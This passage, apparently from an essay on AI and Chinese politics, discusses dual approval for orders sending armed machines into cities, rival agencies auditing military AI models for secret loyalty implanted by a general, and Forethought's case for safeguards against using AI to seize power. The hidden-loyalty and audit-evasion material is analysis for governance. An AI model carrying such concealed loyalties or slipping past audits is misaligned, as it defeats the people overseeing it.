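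Shared control conflicts with the chairman responsibility system, and Xi is unlikely to accept needing someone else's approval for his own orders. The idea would be familiar to Chinese officers at lower levels, where a commander and a political commissar already share responsibility for each unit. The army could require both to approve any order that sent armed machines into a city. This would suit Xi by making it harder for a rogue general to act alone, but he might be less happy that it also preserved a little of officers' power to refuse orders.

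Audits can be similarly one-sided. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the US executive branch has good reason to look for hidden loyalties to a company or a foreign power, but none to look for loyalty to itself. It wants Congress to set up an evaluator that the president does not control. China's legislature could not do this. State security, the party's discipline inspectors and the army's own engineers distrust one another, though, and each could examine the same model. They might well catch a general's secret effort to make it loyal to himself, but none of them would report that it was too loyal to Xi.

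China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) shows that the security side wants a larger role: Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. If his ministry ran that system, it would oversee the army more closely and learn a great deal about the army's AI. In a succession crisis, that knowledge could let the ministry choose the ruler instead of the generals.

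A determined leader could remove most of these safeguards, but Forethought gives two reasons to build them anyway. Some people would seize power only if it were easy, so making it harder prevents some attempts. And when people don't know who will get the chance to seize power, they all have reason to make it difficult.

The second argument is weak while Xi rules, because everyone knows who holds the most power. It would be stronger soon after his death, if several leaders were unsure which of them would prevail. China's leaders adopted power-sharing norms in the 1980s, after Mao, and Xi later dismantled them. His successors might agree that no single office should hold all the access rights, if they did so before one of them had won.
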